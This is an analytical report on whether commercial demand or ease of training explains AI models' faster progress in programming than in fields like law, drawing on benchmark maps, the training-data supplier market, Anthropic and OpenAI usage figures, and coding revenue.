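One objection is that these differences between fields are small compared with differences in models' overall ability. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's methods note swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) If one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, companies can't do much to favour a field, and the demand explanation fails.

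Epoch's article on Claudiness describes two possible worlds that would produce such correlations. In the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want many of them, so developers work on each one separately and all the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, so the correlations can't refute the demand explanation.

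The article treats Claude's unusual profile as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if general training were enough. That isn't decisive either, because a company might buy data for one industry and find that the training helps in others. A better test would be to see whether an unusual skill that nobody has trained for improves along with the rest. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what the models were trained on.

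The wide range of models also inflates the correlations. Some benchmarks have results for models as old as GPT-2, from 2019, and for models from late 2025. The old models do worse on almost any test, which raises the correlations without showing much about how today's models differ. Epoch acknowledges this and adds that many of the correlations are based on few models.

A correlation between models' rankings on two tests doesn't measure how quickly each ability improved. Suppose three successive models score 10%, 50% and 90% on a programming test and 2%, 4% and 6% on a tax test. The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the correlation is 1, even though programming scores rose by 80 points and tax scores by only 4. General ability is a good explanation of why new models beat old ones at nearly everything, but it doesn't explain why the same models are so much better at mathematics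 than at tax.

### Fields that the tests leave out

Both METR and Epoch depend on the benchmarks people have chosen to build. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Both tendencies would overrepresent fast-moving fields. METR's comparison covers hardly any of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

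Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured this imbalance in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a sample of the tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. In a check of 90 examples, its matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

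Computing and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of US employment, but Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks overwhelmingly tested this kind of work, mainly programming. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and law for 0.3%, even though the researchers estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience has shaped benchmarks more than economic value has. Researchers prefer fields where they can state a task in a few sentences and check the result automatically. Managers' combined pay is very large, but few benchmarks test their work. This counts against a simple demand explanation, in which attention follows money, and fits the rival explanation better.

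The strength of this evidence depends on how well benchmarks reflect where companies put their effort. Wang and colleagues treat benchmarks as a main driver of what developers train on. But many of the 43 benchmarks came from university researchers, who have no customers, and AI companies also buy private training tasks that never appear in a public benchmark. The benchmarks could therefore reflect what is convenient for academics rather than what brings companies revenue. Total pay is also a rough measure of commercial demand, since a firm that spends heavily on managers may not want to buy an AI manager.

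Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reaches a different conclusion about money, inferring that the AI community is focusing on the largest labour markets first. Mercor selected 29 benchmarks and matched them to occupations in a similar way, counting a work task as covered if at least five benchmark questions corresponded to it. It found at least one covered task in 208 of 923 occupations, and estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Among tasks with similar exposure to AI, those in occupations with a larger total wage bill were more likely to be covered.

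Mercor recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI companies, so a mostly blank map helps advertise its services. Its choice of benchmarks matters more. It gave priority to economically valuable tasks, included its own tests of professional work, and limited the number of benchmarks per group of occupations, largely because software is so overrepresented. Those choices remove much of the imbalance that Wang and colleagues measured and make Mercor more likely to find a link with wages. Mercor calls the results provisional.

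The two maps are compatible if the number of tests in a field depends on convenience, but researchers who set out to test commercially useful work choose where to look based on money. Law has a tiny share of the examples in the first map, yet five of the seven legal occupations have some coverage in the second. Within law, Mercor found that benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could help with much of that work too.

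## Measuring where training money and effort went

Benchmarks show what people choose to test, which may differ from what AI companies train on. These companies rarely publish what they spend on each field, so outsiders have to estimate it from the prices and revenues of training data suppliers, which are partly known. AI companies also occasionally reveal how many training tasks they used.

### The market for training data

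AI companies buy expert data (examples, tasks and grading criteria that professionals write) and RL environments, often from the same supplier. Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing mainly sold human-labelled data before they added environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 newer companies that specialise in environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The larger firms have started to buy these companies. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) by Foody, Mercor's chief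 executive.

Training data and environments have only a few big customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends the most on data, that Anthropic buys environments from more than a dozen suppliers, and that Google DeepMind leaves much of the buying to individual research teams. These companies try to keep what they buy secret. Scale AI was one of the largest suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed much of its business, several AI companies mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most.

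The best financial evidence is about Mercor. According to documents seen by The Information, it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). In a *Financial Times* profile, Bethan Staton put average pay at $95 an hour. At that rate, the contractors' share for the half-year paid for about 4.3 million hours of expert work, equivalent to some 4,300 people working full time.

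The research firm Sacra gives much larger figures for Mercor. It estimates that annualized revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is calculated by extending the current pace over a full year, so for a company growing this fast it is far more than customers have paid.

Sacra estimates that spending nearly quadrupled, from $760 million to $3 billion. But these totals combine every field, so they can't show whether effort in programming grew faster than effort elsewhere, as the demand explanation requires. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), but the list doesn't show how the money is divided among these professions.

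### What environments and tasks cost

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine of them in writing. The sample is small, and people who sell environments have a reason to say the market is booming. The prices they gave were fairly consistent, however. The price of a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Kourabi and Patel work.

| What the AI company buys | Typical price in early 2026 |
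|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software engineering task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Prices in China are similar. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of what a user did in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for data that captures a complete piece of work.

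Developers pay more for exclusive use of training tasks, so their spending is a poor guide to how many tasks they get. One company might pay $1 million for tasks that a rival could have had for $200,000 to $250,000 by agreeing to share them. The first company would have spent four or five times as much for the same tasks.

Purchased training data also varies widely in quality. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese data order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully made, and the rest was padding.

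### Which fields companies bought first

Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that mathematics and coding came first. A researcher at a newer AI lab said tasks in these two fields were still the most plentiful. By early 2026, office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer databases had become a major area of growth. Kourabi and Patel also found that coding was most in demand, and that spending on photography, music and design had increased. They describe Anthropic as still focused on code but buying more for computer use and biology.

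This order fits both explanations. The founder who said that labs favour what is "valuable" and "quantifiable" gave both reasons. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, also cites both, attributing the early market in coding and computer use to high economic value, detailed records of each action and relatively clean checking.

Mathematics is more informative because it is about as easy to check as any field. One interviewee thought purchases of mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said such tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less than hoped. If purchases are falling, companies aren't simply buying whatever a computer can grade. But the evidence for a decline is the impression of one or two people, and companies may be buying fewer mathematics tasks because they can easily write their own.

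Few figures show how much training material developers used in each field. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser. At $20,000 each, and taking "hundreds" to mean 200 to 900, the copies would have cost between $4 million and $18 million. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At $200 to $2,000 each, those tasks would cost between $5 million and $49 million. This was a serious effort in programming, but Kourabi and Patel give no matching number for law or finance, so we can't tell from the count how far DeepSeek favoured programming over other fields.

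### A billion dollars or tens of millions

Estimates of what Anthropic spends on RL environments differ by a factor of ten or more. The Information reported in September 2025, in an article that Barber and Denain cite, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the next year. Wing VC estimated in January 2026 that the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year.

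The figures differ partly because the larger one was planned spending, while Wing VC estimated the value of contracts signed in 2025. Wing VC expected spending to grow three to five times going into 2026. At that rate, a company that spent $50 million in 2025 would spend $150 million to $250 million in 2026, which is still well short of $1 billion.

The estimates also differ in scope. Wing VC counted only suppliers that focus on coding and computer use, so its figure leaves out other fields and anything Anthropic built for itself. The billion-dollar figure may cover much more. ForkLog, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and RL environments combined, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

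The contract sizes described in the interviews provide a rough check. If Anthropic had twelve suppliers and paid each $1 million a quarter, it would spend $48 million a year, which agrees with Wing VC's figure. To spend $1 billion, it would have to pay each supplier about $21 million a quarter, and the interviewees described few contracts of that size. Anthropic therefore more likely paid environment suppliers tens of millions in 2025. The $1 billion report is better evidence of how much the company was prepared to increase its effort.

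Figures for China conflict for similar reasons. Huxiu puts the country's core budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. Yet *Forbes* estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms alone, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for environments, so it probably includes cheaper work that Huxiu leaves out.

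### What $10 million buys

Suppose an AI company has $10 million to spend on either programming tasks with automatic tests or legal tasks with rubrics. Recruiters advertise up to $120 an hour for software engineers and $400 for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Assume that each task takes six hours of expert time, including a check by a second expert. Assume also that the supplier pays experts two thirds of its price, as Mercor does, so the company pays $1.50 for every dollar an expert earns.

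The developer also has to pay for the computing power used in training. Barber and Denain report that Mechanize, a start-up that builds software engineering environments, estimates this at about $2,400 per task.

| | Programming task | Legal task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert pay (6 hours) | $720 | $2,400 |
| Price to the AI company | $1,080 | $3,600 |
| Tasks for $10 million, without computing power | about 9,300 | about 2,800 |
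| Price with $2,400 of computing power | $3,480 | $6,000 |
| Tasks for $10 million, with computing power | about 2,900 | about 1,700 |

The company gets more than three times as many programming tasks as legal tasks if it counts only the cost of data, but 1.7 times as many once it includes computing power. Lawyers' high pay is therefore a smaller obstacle than the data costs alone suggest. The estimate understates the cost of law in one respect, because it assumes that practice costs the same in both fields. A second model has to read and grade every legal memo, whereas running a program's tests costs very little.

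The legal task in this example costs more than the $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the usual maximum. At the same supplier margin, $2,000 pays for about 11 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, or 3.3 hours of a lawyer's time at $400. Most legal tasks must take less time than the example assumes or use lawyers who earn less than the advertised rate, unless prices rose between the interviews and October 2026, when PYMNTS published its figures.

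Legal work may also need a realistic simulated office for training. Ten copies of complex business software at $300,000 each would cost $3 million, leaving $7 million for about 1,200 tasks and their computing power. Each copy can support hundreds of tasks, and the company can reuse it for later models, so adding the same number of legal tasks again would cost less than the first set.

### Why high pay doesn't prove high priority

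Pay is probably a poor measure of what AI companies care about most. There is evidence that they buy more coding tasks than anything else, yet training work in law and medicine pays far more than training work in software. Mercor pays radiologists up to $375 an hour, according to Staton.

An hourly rate mostly reflects what the expert could earn elsewhere. Lawyers who can charge clients several hundred dollars an hour won't write rubrics for $50, even if the AI company cares little about law. The rate can also include a premium for knowledge that isn't available any other way. Foody told TechCrunch that companies don't want to give AI labs the data needed to automate their work, so the labs hire the companies' former employees (*How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*). Top rates are also unusual. ForkLog reports that only about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, another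 supplier, earn more than $90 an hour.

The number of paid hours depends on how hard the work is to check. A programmer can write a test once, and a computer can run it on every attempt. If a lawyer has to read some of the memos to check the grading model, the company pays for more of the lawyer's time as training goes on. A large legal budget can therefore be a sign that the work is hard to check. That budget could even fall while effort rises, if the company replaced the lawyers with a good enough grading model and spent the savings on more attempts.

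Comparing how fast spending grew in each field partly avoids this problem. The demand explanation depends on growth in effort, which a constant difference in pay doesn't affect. If lawyers always cost three times as much as engineers, a company that doubles its spending on both has doubled its effort in both. Researchers would only need to correct for changes in pay and in the amount of checking per task. This requires budgets by field for at least two dates, which outsiders don't have.

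### Effort that suppliers never see

Public code is the largest free source of tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories. The project used software to select changes that came with tests, and a language model to write instructions for installing each program. It then ran the tests before and after each change to confirm that the change fixed something. This left 21,336 usable tasks. At the $1,080 per task in the example above, they would have cost about $23 million.

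How researchers count these free tasks affects which explanation of the same progress looks better. If they measure effort in dollars, programming seems to improve a lot for little money, which makes it look highly trainable. If they count tasks instead, programming seems to have received a huge amount of effort, which makes developers' priorities look more important. A careful comparison has to report both measures, because relying on one would be misleading.

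Free tasks can be flawed. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. Programming tasks also need expert checking, though less than legal tasks do.

AI companies also build a growing share of their environments themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave three reasons: avoiding suppliers' margins, keeping training priorities secret, and having in-house expertise in subjects such as AI research. The last two make supplier data especially misleading. A company's own engineers are experts in programming and machine learning but rarely in tax or medicine, so it can do more of the programming work without buying anything. Supplier revenue would then understate effort in the fields that the demand explanation says companies favoured. Google also doesn't need to pay anyone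 to copy Docs, Sheets and Gmail, because it already owns them.

Computing power is a much bigger expense than data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. The $1 billion OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in 2025 was about a tenth of that year's spending on this computing power. Two fields could have equal data budgets while the model trained ten times as much in one of them. Staff time is just as hard to divide among fields, since a researcher who improves the training software helps all of them.

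AI companies can measure this much better than outsiders can. According to Huxiu, large Chinese developers now test how much each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. If a company ran the same test by field, increasing effort equally in each, it would have a direct measure of trainability in law and in programming, but it would also have good commercial reasons not to publish the results.

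## Reading usage data without reversing cause and effect

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on what people use their products for. On some of these products, programming has by far the largest usage share (the fraction of recorded use in one field). This could be a result of earlier progress in programming, because customers also use a product for what it already does well. If so, people are making an error of reverse causality when they cite the figures, as they often do, as proof that demand drew companies towards programming.

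### The Anthropic Economic Index

The longest public series of usage data comes from Anthropic. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Claude to match each of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, to the closest of nearly 20,000 work tasks in a US government catalogue. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, though these occupations employ only about 4% of American workers. The sample left out business customers. The matching was also based on the task rather than the user's occupation, so a question about diet counts as a dietitian's work even if it comes from someone trying to lose weight.

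*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added a sample from Anthropic's programming interface (API), which lets companies build Claude into their own software. Later reports repeated both measurements.

| Sample | Computing share on Claude.ai | Computing share in the API |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 37.2% | not measured |
| February to March 2025 | 39.6% | not measured |
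| August 2025 | 36.9% | 44% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 35% | about 50% |

The last API figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's March 2026 report, which gives a 14% rise since August. Anthropic explains that coding has been moving from the chat website to Claude Code, its coding agent, whose traffic counts towards the API.

The series is too rough to draw conclusions from small changes. For November 2025, Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) gives shares of 34% and 46% in one chapter and 36% and 52% in another. The March report gives 35% for Claude.ai in February but also reports an 18% fall since August, which would put the share at about 30%. These discrepancies are as large as most of the changes in the table. Anthropic's June 2026 report describes computing's share of use as comparable to the share of its survey respondents who work in computing jobs, roughly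 30%, but Anthropic had changed its sampling method by then.

### Why programming is a small part of ChatGPT use

OpenAI's study found a very different pattern of use. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, writing and looking for information accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The researchers used an automated system to classify 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports that only 4.2% of messages were about programming.

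Part of the difference comes from the customers. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* puts the share of messages unrelated to work at over 70%. Even if every programming message were for work, programming would be only about 14% of work messages, so personal use doesn't explain the whole gap. Because ChatGPT has so many users, a small share of its messages can still be a lot of programming in total.

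The study covered only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so it missed companies that use OpenAI's models in other ways. Programmers can also use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead of ChatGPT. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use inside OpenAI. A programmer who switches to Codex lowers programming's share of ChatGPT messages but may be using AI for more programming than before.

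The two companies also count different things. OpenAI counted messages about computer programming, while Anthropic's category includes any task typical of a computing or mathematical job, such as designing a network. Even within Anthropic's data, the share depends on the definition. When Anthropic classified conversations in chat and Cowork (its agent for general office work) by what Claude produced, code and technical work made up only about a sixth. Someone who asks why a program crashes, for example, may get an explanation rather than code.

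### Equal demand, unequal use

An invented example shows why none of these shares measures demand. Three fields each have 1,000 people who want to use an AI model for a task. Models succeed at 80% of the tasks in the first field, 30% in the second and 20% in the third. People keep using the model for tasks it succeeds at and give up on the rest, which leaves 800, 300 and 200 uses. The first field has 800 of the 1,300 uses, or about 62%, even though demand is the same in all three.

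If people lose patience with unreliable tools, the imbalance is greater. For example, if use were proportional to the square of the success rate, the first field would account for about 83% of use.

Unequal demand could produce the same usage data. If 1,600, 600 and 400 people wanted help in the three fields, and models succeeded at half the tasks in each, there would again be 800, 300 and 200 uses.

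Researchers could recover demand by dividing each field's use by its success rate if they knew the success rate on all the tasks people want done. The published rates cover only the tasks people bring to AI, and Anthropic warns in its January 2026 report that users may avoid tasks they expect AI to fail at. If users in the example learned to bring only the 1,300 tasks that work, the recorded success rate would be 100% in every field. Dividing by it would change nothing, so the first field would still seem to have 62% of the demand.

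Published success rates are also hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. In the same report, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 61% of software development requests and 78% of requests for help with everyday life. But the software requests were harder, since Claude estimated that they would take a professional 3.3 hours on average, compared with 1.8 hours for the everyday ones.

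### How use and capability reinforce each other

A model's strengths attract users. Handa and colleagues compared two Claude models that were available at the same time. People used Claude 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for software and Claude 3 Opus relatively more for creative writing and education. Outside tests had already rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet as strong at coding. Different kinds of people may have chosen each model, but the models' strengths are a likely reason for the pattern.

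Users can also make a model more capable, because they bring in money that a company can spend on training, and developers can learn from their requests where the model fails. This feedback may reach the model indirectly. At the time of the first Economic Index paper, Anthropic did not train its models on users' conversations by default, but its staff could still study overall patterns of use.

Together these effects can widen a small early lead. Suppose two fields have equal demand, but models succeed at 40% of tasks in the first and 30% in the second, perhaps because the first is easier to train on. Use is proportional to success, so the first field gets four sevenths of it. Each year the company can add a total of 10 percentage points of success, which it divides in proportion to use. After seven years the success rates are 80% and 60%, and the gap has doubled to 20 points. If the company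 had divided its effort equally, the rates would be 75% and 65%, and the gap would still be 10 points.

In this example, the company's priorities caused half of the final gap. But customers never wanted the first field more than the second, and the company favoured the first only because the model was already better at it. Evidence that a company followed its users therefore supports a role for priorities, but does not show that commercial demand started the process.

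### Telling demand from capability

One approach is to look for changes in demand while the models stay the same, as happens around tax deadlines. Anthropic found that on April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They dropped sharply on April 16. Claude's ability to help with tax can't have risen and fallen that much in two days, so use responds to demand as well as to capability.

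Comparing American states works in a similar way, because they all have access to the same models. In the November 2025 data, the share of a state's workers in computing jobs explained nearly two thirds of the differences between states in use per person. States with twice the share tended to have about 28% more use per person. This shows that people with computing work use Claude more, given what it is good at, but not why Anthropic made it good at computing.

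Wages, software budgets and outsourcing contracts from before language models existed are useful evidence of demand, because the models' abilities can't have influenced them. If computing workers earned twice the average wage, their 4% of jobs would account for about 8% of all pay, far below computing's share of Claude use. Much of the difference could be due to a chatbot's inability to do physical work. The rest could come from models' greater skill at programming or programmers' willingness to try new tools.

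Outsourcing is closer to buying AI, since the customer has already decided to let an outsider do the work. But work that companies can specify and check is easier to outsource and also easier to train a model on. Demand and ease of training would therefore both predict rapid progress in heavily outsourced fields.

Demand can also exist where usage is low. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, but only 4% of sessions were for management tasks. Many respondents named judgement and management as things AI lacks. The survey isn't representative of the public, but it suggests that managers are keen to use AI and mostly use it for something other than managing. The low share of management sessions is therefore weak evidence of a lack of demand for AI that can manage.

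A new release can show how capability affects usage if it improved a field for reasons unrelated to demand there. Appel and colleagues found that searching databases and other sources grew from 0.03% of Claude.ai use in early 2025 to 0.49% in August, probably because Anthropic had added web search in March. The first figure therefore probably understated demand for search. But Anthropic presumably added the feature because it expected people to want it, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would be a general improvement, such as the ability to read longer documents, that happened to help with contracts more than with code. A rise in legal use afterwards would then be an effect of capability.

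Appel and colleagues found that computing tasks cost API customers over 50% more than sales tasks, yet dominated use. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use. They concluded that capability and the economic value of automating a task matter more than cost. But customers would tolerate high prices if the model worked unusually well or if they badly needed the work done, so this result doesn't separate capability from demand.

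### What the timing shows

If use followed capability, programming's share of use should have risen only after models improved at it. The best published data for checking this come from the February 2025 launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was particularly strong at coding. In *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Anthropic (2025) analysed a million conversations from the 11 days after the launch. Computing's share of conversations was 39.6%, up from 37.2% about two months earlier. Anthropic had expected a rise because the new model scored better on coding tests.

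Education's share also rose, from 9.3% to 11.0%. That was a relative increase of 18%, compared with 6% for computing. Improvement mainly in coding does not explain this well. The academic calendar may explain it better, since the earlier sample came from December and January, when many students are on holiday. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model for classifying conversations and stopped removing conversations unrelated to any occupation. With only one sample before the launch, nobody can tell whether the rise had already begun.

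According to Karpathy, a larger jump came in December 2025, when coding agents began to work. Anthropic sampled usage in mid-November and early the following February. Computing's share barely changed on Claude.ai but rose from 46% to about 50% in the API, where Claude Code's traffic appears. This is the order one would expect if use followed capability.

The way Anthropic counts API traffic could produce the same rise. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and each one counts separately. If the amount of coding stayed the same but each job produced 17% more requests, computing's share would go from 46% to 50%. The Claude.ai figures have a different problem, because personal conversations grew from 35% to 42% of use over the same months. PPC Land notes that a Super Bowl advertising campaign brought in many first-time users. An influx of people asking about sports results can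 lower coding's share of use even if the amount of coding increases.

Codex grew quickly after the same jump. Johnston and colleagues report that its active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. This also fits the idea that a capable product attracts users, including in fields it wasn't designed for. But the growth figures don't show how much of the new use came from better models and how much from changes to the product or its marketing.

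The larger limitation is that the Economic Index begins in December 2024, after programming had pulled ahead. By then OpenAI had trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was known for its coding. The Index's early samples also cover only about a week each and are months apart. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which would let researchers see whether use rises before or after a new model's launch. To find out whether customers wanted help with programming before AI was good at it, researchers would need usage records or sales forecasts from 2024 and earlier.

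## Coding revenue and the feedback from developers

If paying customers drew AI companies into programming, revenue, or good reasons to expect it, should have come before models were good at programming. The release dates of the companies' coding products and some revenue figures are public, but the companies haven't published sales forecasts from those years.

### Capability came before revenue

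Language models first learned to program largely as a by-product of general training. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, could write simple Python programs although they hadn't specifically trained it to. They then trained another model, Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public GitHub repositories. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues reported that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none.

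GitHub built Codex into Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It released a free preview in June 2021 and began charging $10 a month a year later. Expected revenue might explain this first step, since Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and tens of millions of programmers already used GitHub. Existing revenue can't explain it, because nobody had a large business in AI-written code yet.

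The table shows what came next. The 2024 and 2025 percentages are the companies' own results on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs. Revenue is annualized. Cursor is a code editor built around AI models, including Claude.

| Date | Model or product | Programming result | Coding revenue | Known investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Codex model, Copilot preview | 28.8% of short problems | None | 159 GB of public code |
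| June to October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its upgrade | 33%, then 49% | Cursor: about $100 million by January 2025 | No figure for coding |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code preview | 62% | Claude Code: just launched | Anthropic: about $2.50 of computing per $1 of revenue |
| April to May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex agent | About 70% | No figure | Few resources compared with ChatGPT |
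| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% for Opus 4.5 | Claude Code: about $1 billion | Anthropic: about $1.50 of computing per $1 of revenue |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a different test | Claude Code: about $14 billion (estimate) | Anthropic: about $0.48 of computing per $1 of revenue |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most informative case. Coding customers can't have paid for much of the work that made it good at programming, because Anthropic's revenue from all its products was only $41 million in 2023 (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

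Investors covered the computing costs that Anthropic's sales did not. Lorica reports that the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, including the cost of training new models. By the last quarter of the year it earned about 67 cents, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). These figures cover the whole company, not only programming, but they show that it was spending well ahead of its sales. If demand caused the early effort in programming, it was future demand that Anthropic and its investors expected.

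Some direct evidence of what Anthropic expected comes from MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI's Economic Engine*, which quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, on why it focused on coding. He said Anthropic wanted to speed up AI research and needed income to pay for its own, and coding was a huge market full of people keen to try new tools. But Douglas also called coding "uniquely tractable", because the data exists and a computer can run the tests, so he gave both the demand explanation and its rival. He was speaking after coding had already succeeded, when it was easier to remember the decision as a commercial plan.

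### Late 2025 and the money that followed

Capability also rose before revenue when coding agents became reliable. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, dates the jump in capability to November 2025, with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, and the jump in revenue to April 2026. He mentions that Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Uber had set that budget in 2025, so at least one large customer didn't foresee how much coding help it would want until the better models were available.

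*Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion in February 2026, over $6 billion at the end of March and over $14 billion in June. Only the February figure comes from Anthropic. The data firm TickerTrends extrapolated the other two.

Some of this growth came from higher prices. Willison found that Anthropic had switched business customers from plans with included usage to plans that charged for usage, and that Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as the model before it. Revenue therefore grew faster than the amount of work customers wanted done.

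Revenue growth also slowed when Anthropic's models lost ground to rivals. The company's total revenue grew about two and a half times between the first and second quarters of 2026, then by 47% in the third quarter, to the $17.0 billion Anthropic reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when the company's models compared less well with rivals', though he also mentions claims that people use the models less in summer.

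OpenAI introduced its Codex agent, which shares only its name with the 2021 model, in April 2025. According to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), OpenAI treated the agent as a research project with far fewer resources than ChatGPT, and it had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. OpenAI then released a stronger coding model and a desktop app, and by June Codex had 5 million users. The article attributes this push to OpenAI's desire for business customers, who had lifted Anthropic's revenue above OpenAI's.

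This is good evidence that demand can redirect a company's effort. However, OpenAI's models were already strong at programming by then, so Anthropic's sales may explain why OpenAI worked harder on coding agents in 2026 but not why models became better at programming than at law or tax.

### How much of the revenue comes from coding

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The accounts divide revenue by how customers pay. Usage fees brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026).

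The most quoted figure on coding concerns users of Anthropic's Enterprise plan in the third quarter of 2026. Those who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much. 极客公园 then describes business users of Claude Code in general as spending 20 times more, but the figure applies only to the heaviest users.

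A fairer comparison uses the average developer, who cost $150 to $250 a month in April 2026 according to Anthropic's documentation, as reported in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic more than doubles its public estimate of average daily Claude Code* (2026). That is at least two to three times the $75 figure, although the figures come from different months. Programmers spend more than other office workers, but the typical gap is much smaller than 20 to 1.

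Programmers are also worth more to Anthropic than the revenue from their own use. In the prospectus, the company says that developers try Claude, then persuade their employers to buy it for more people. It also says that it organises its research priorities around business use. A company that sells this way has a commercial reason to please programmers even if most of its future revenue comes from other departments.

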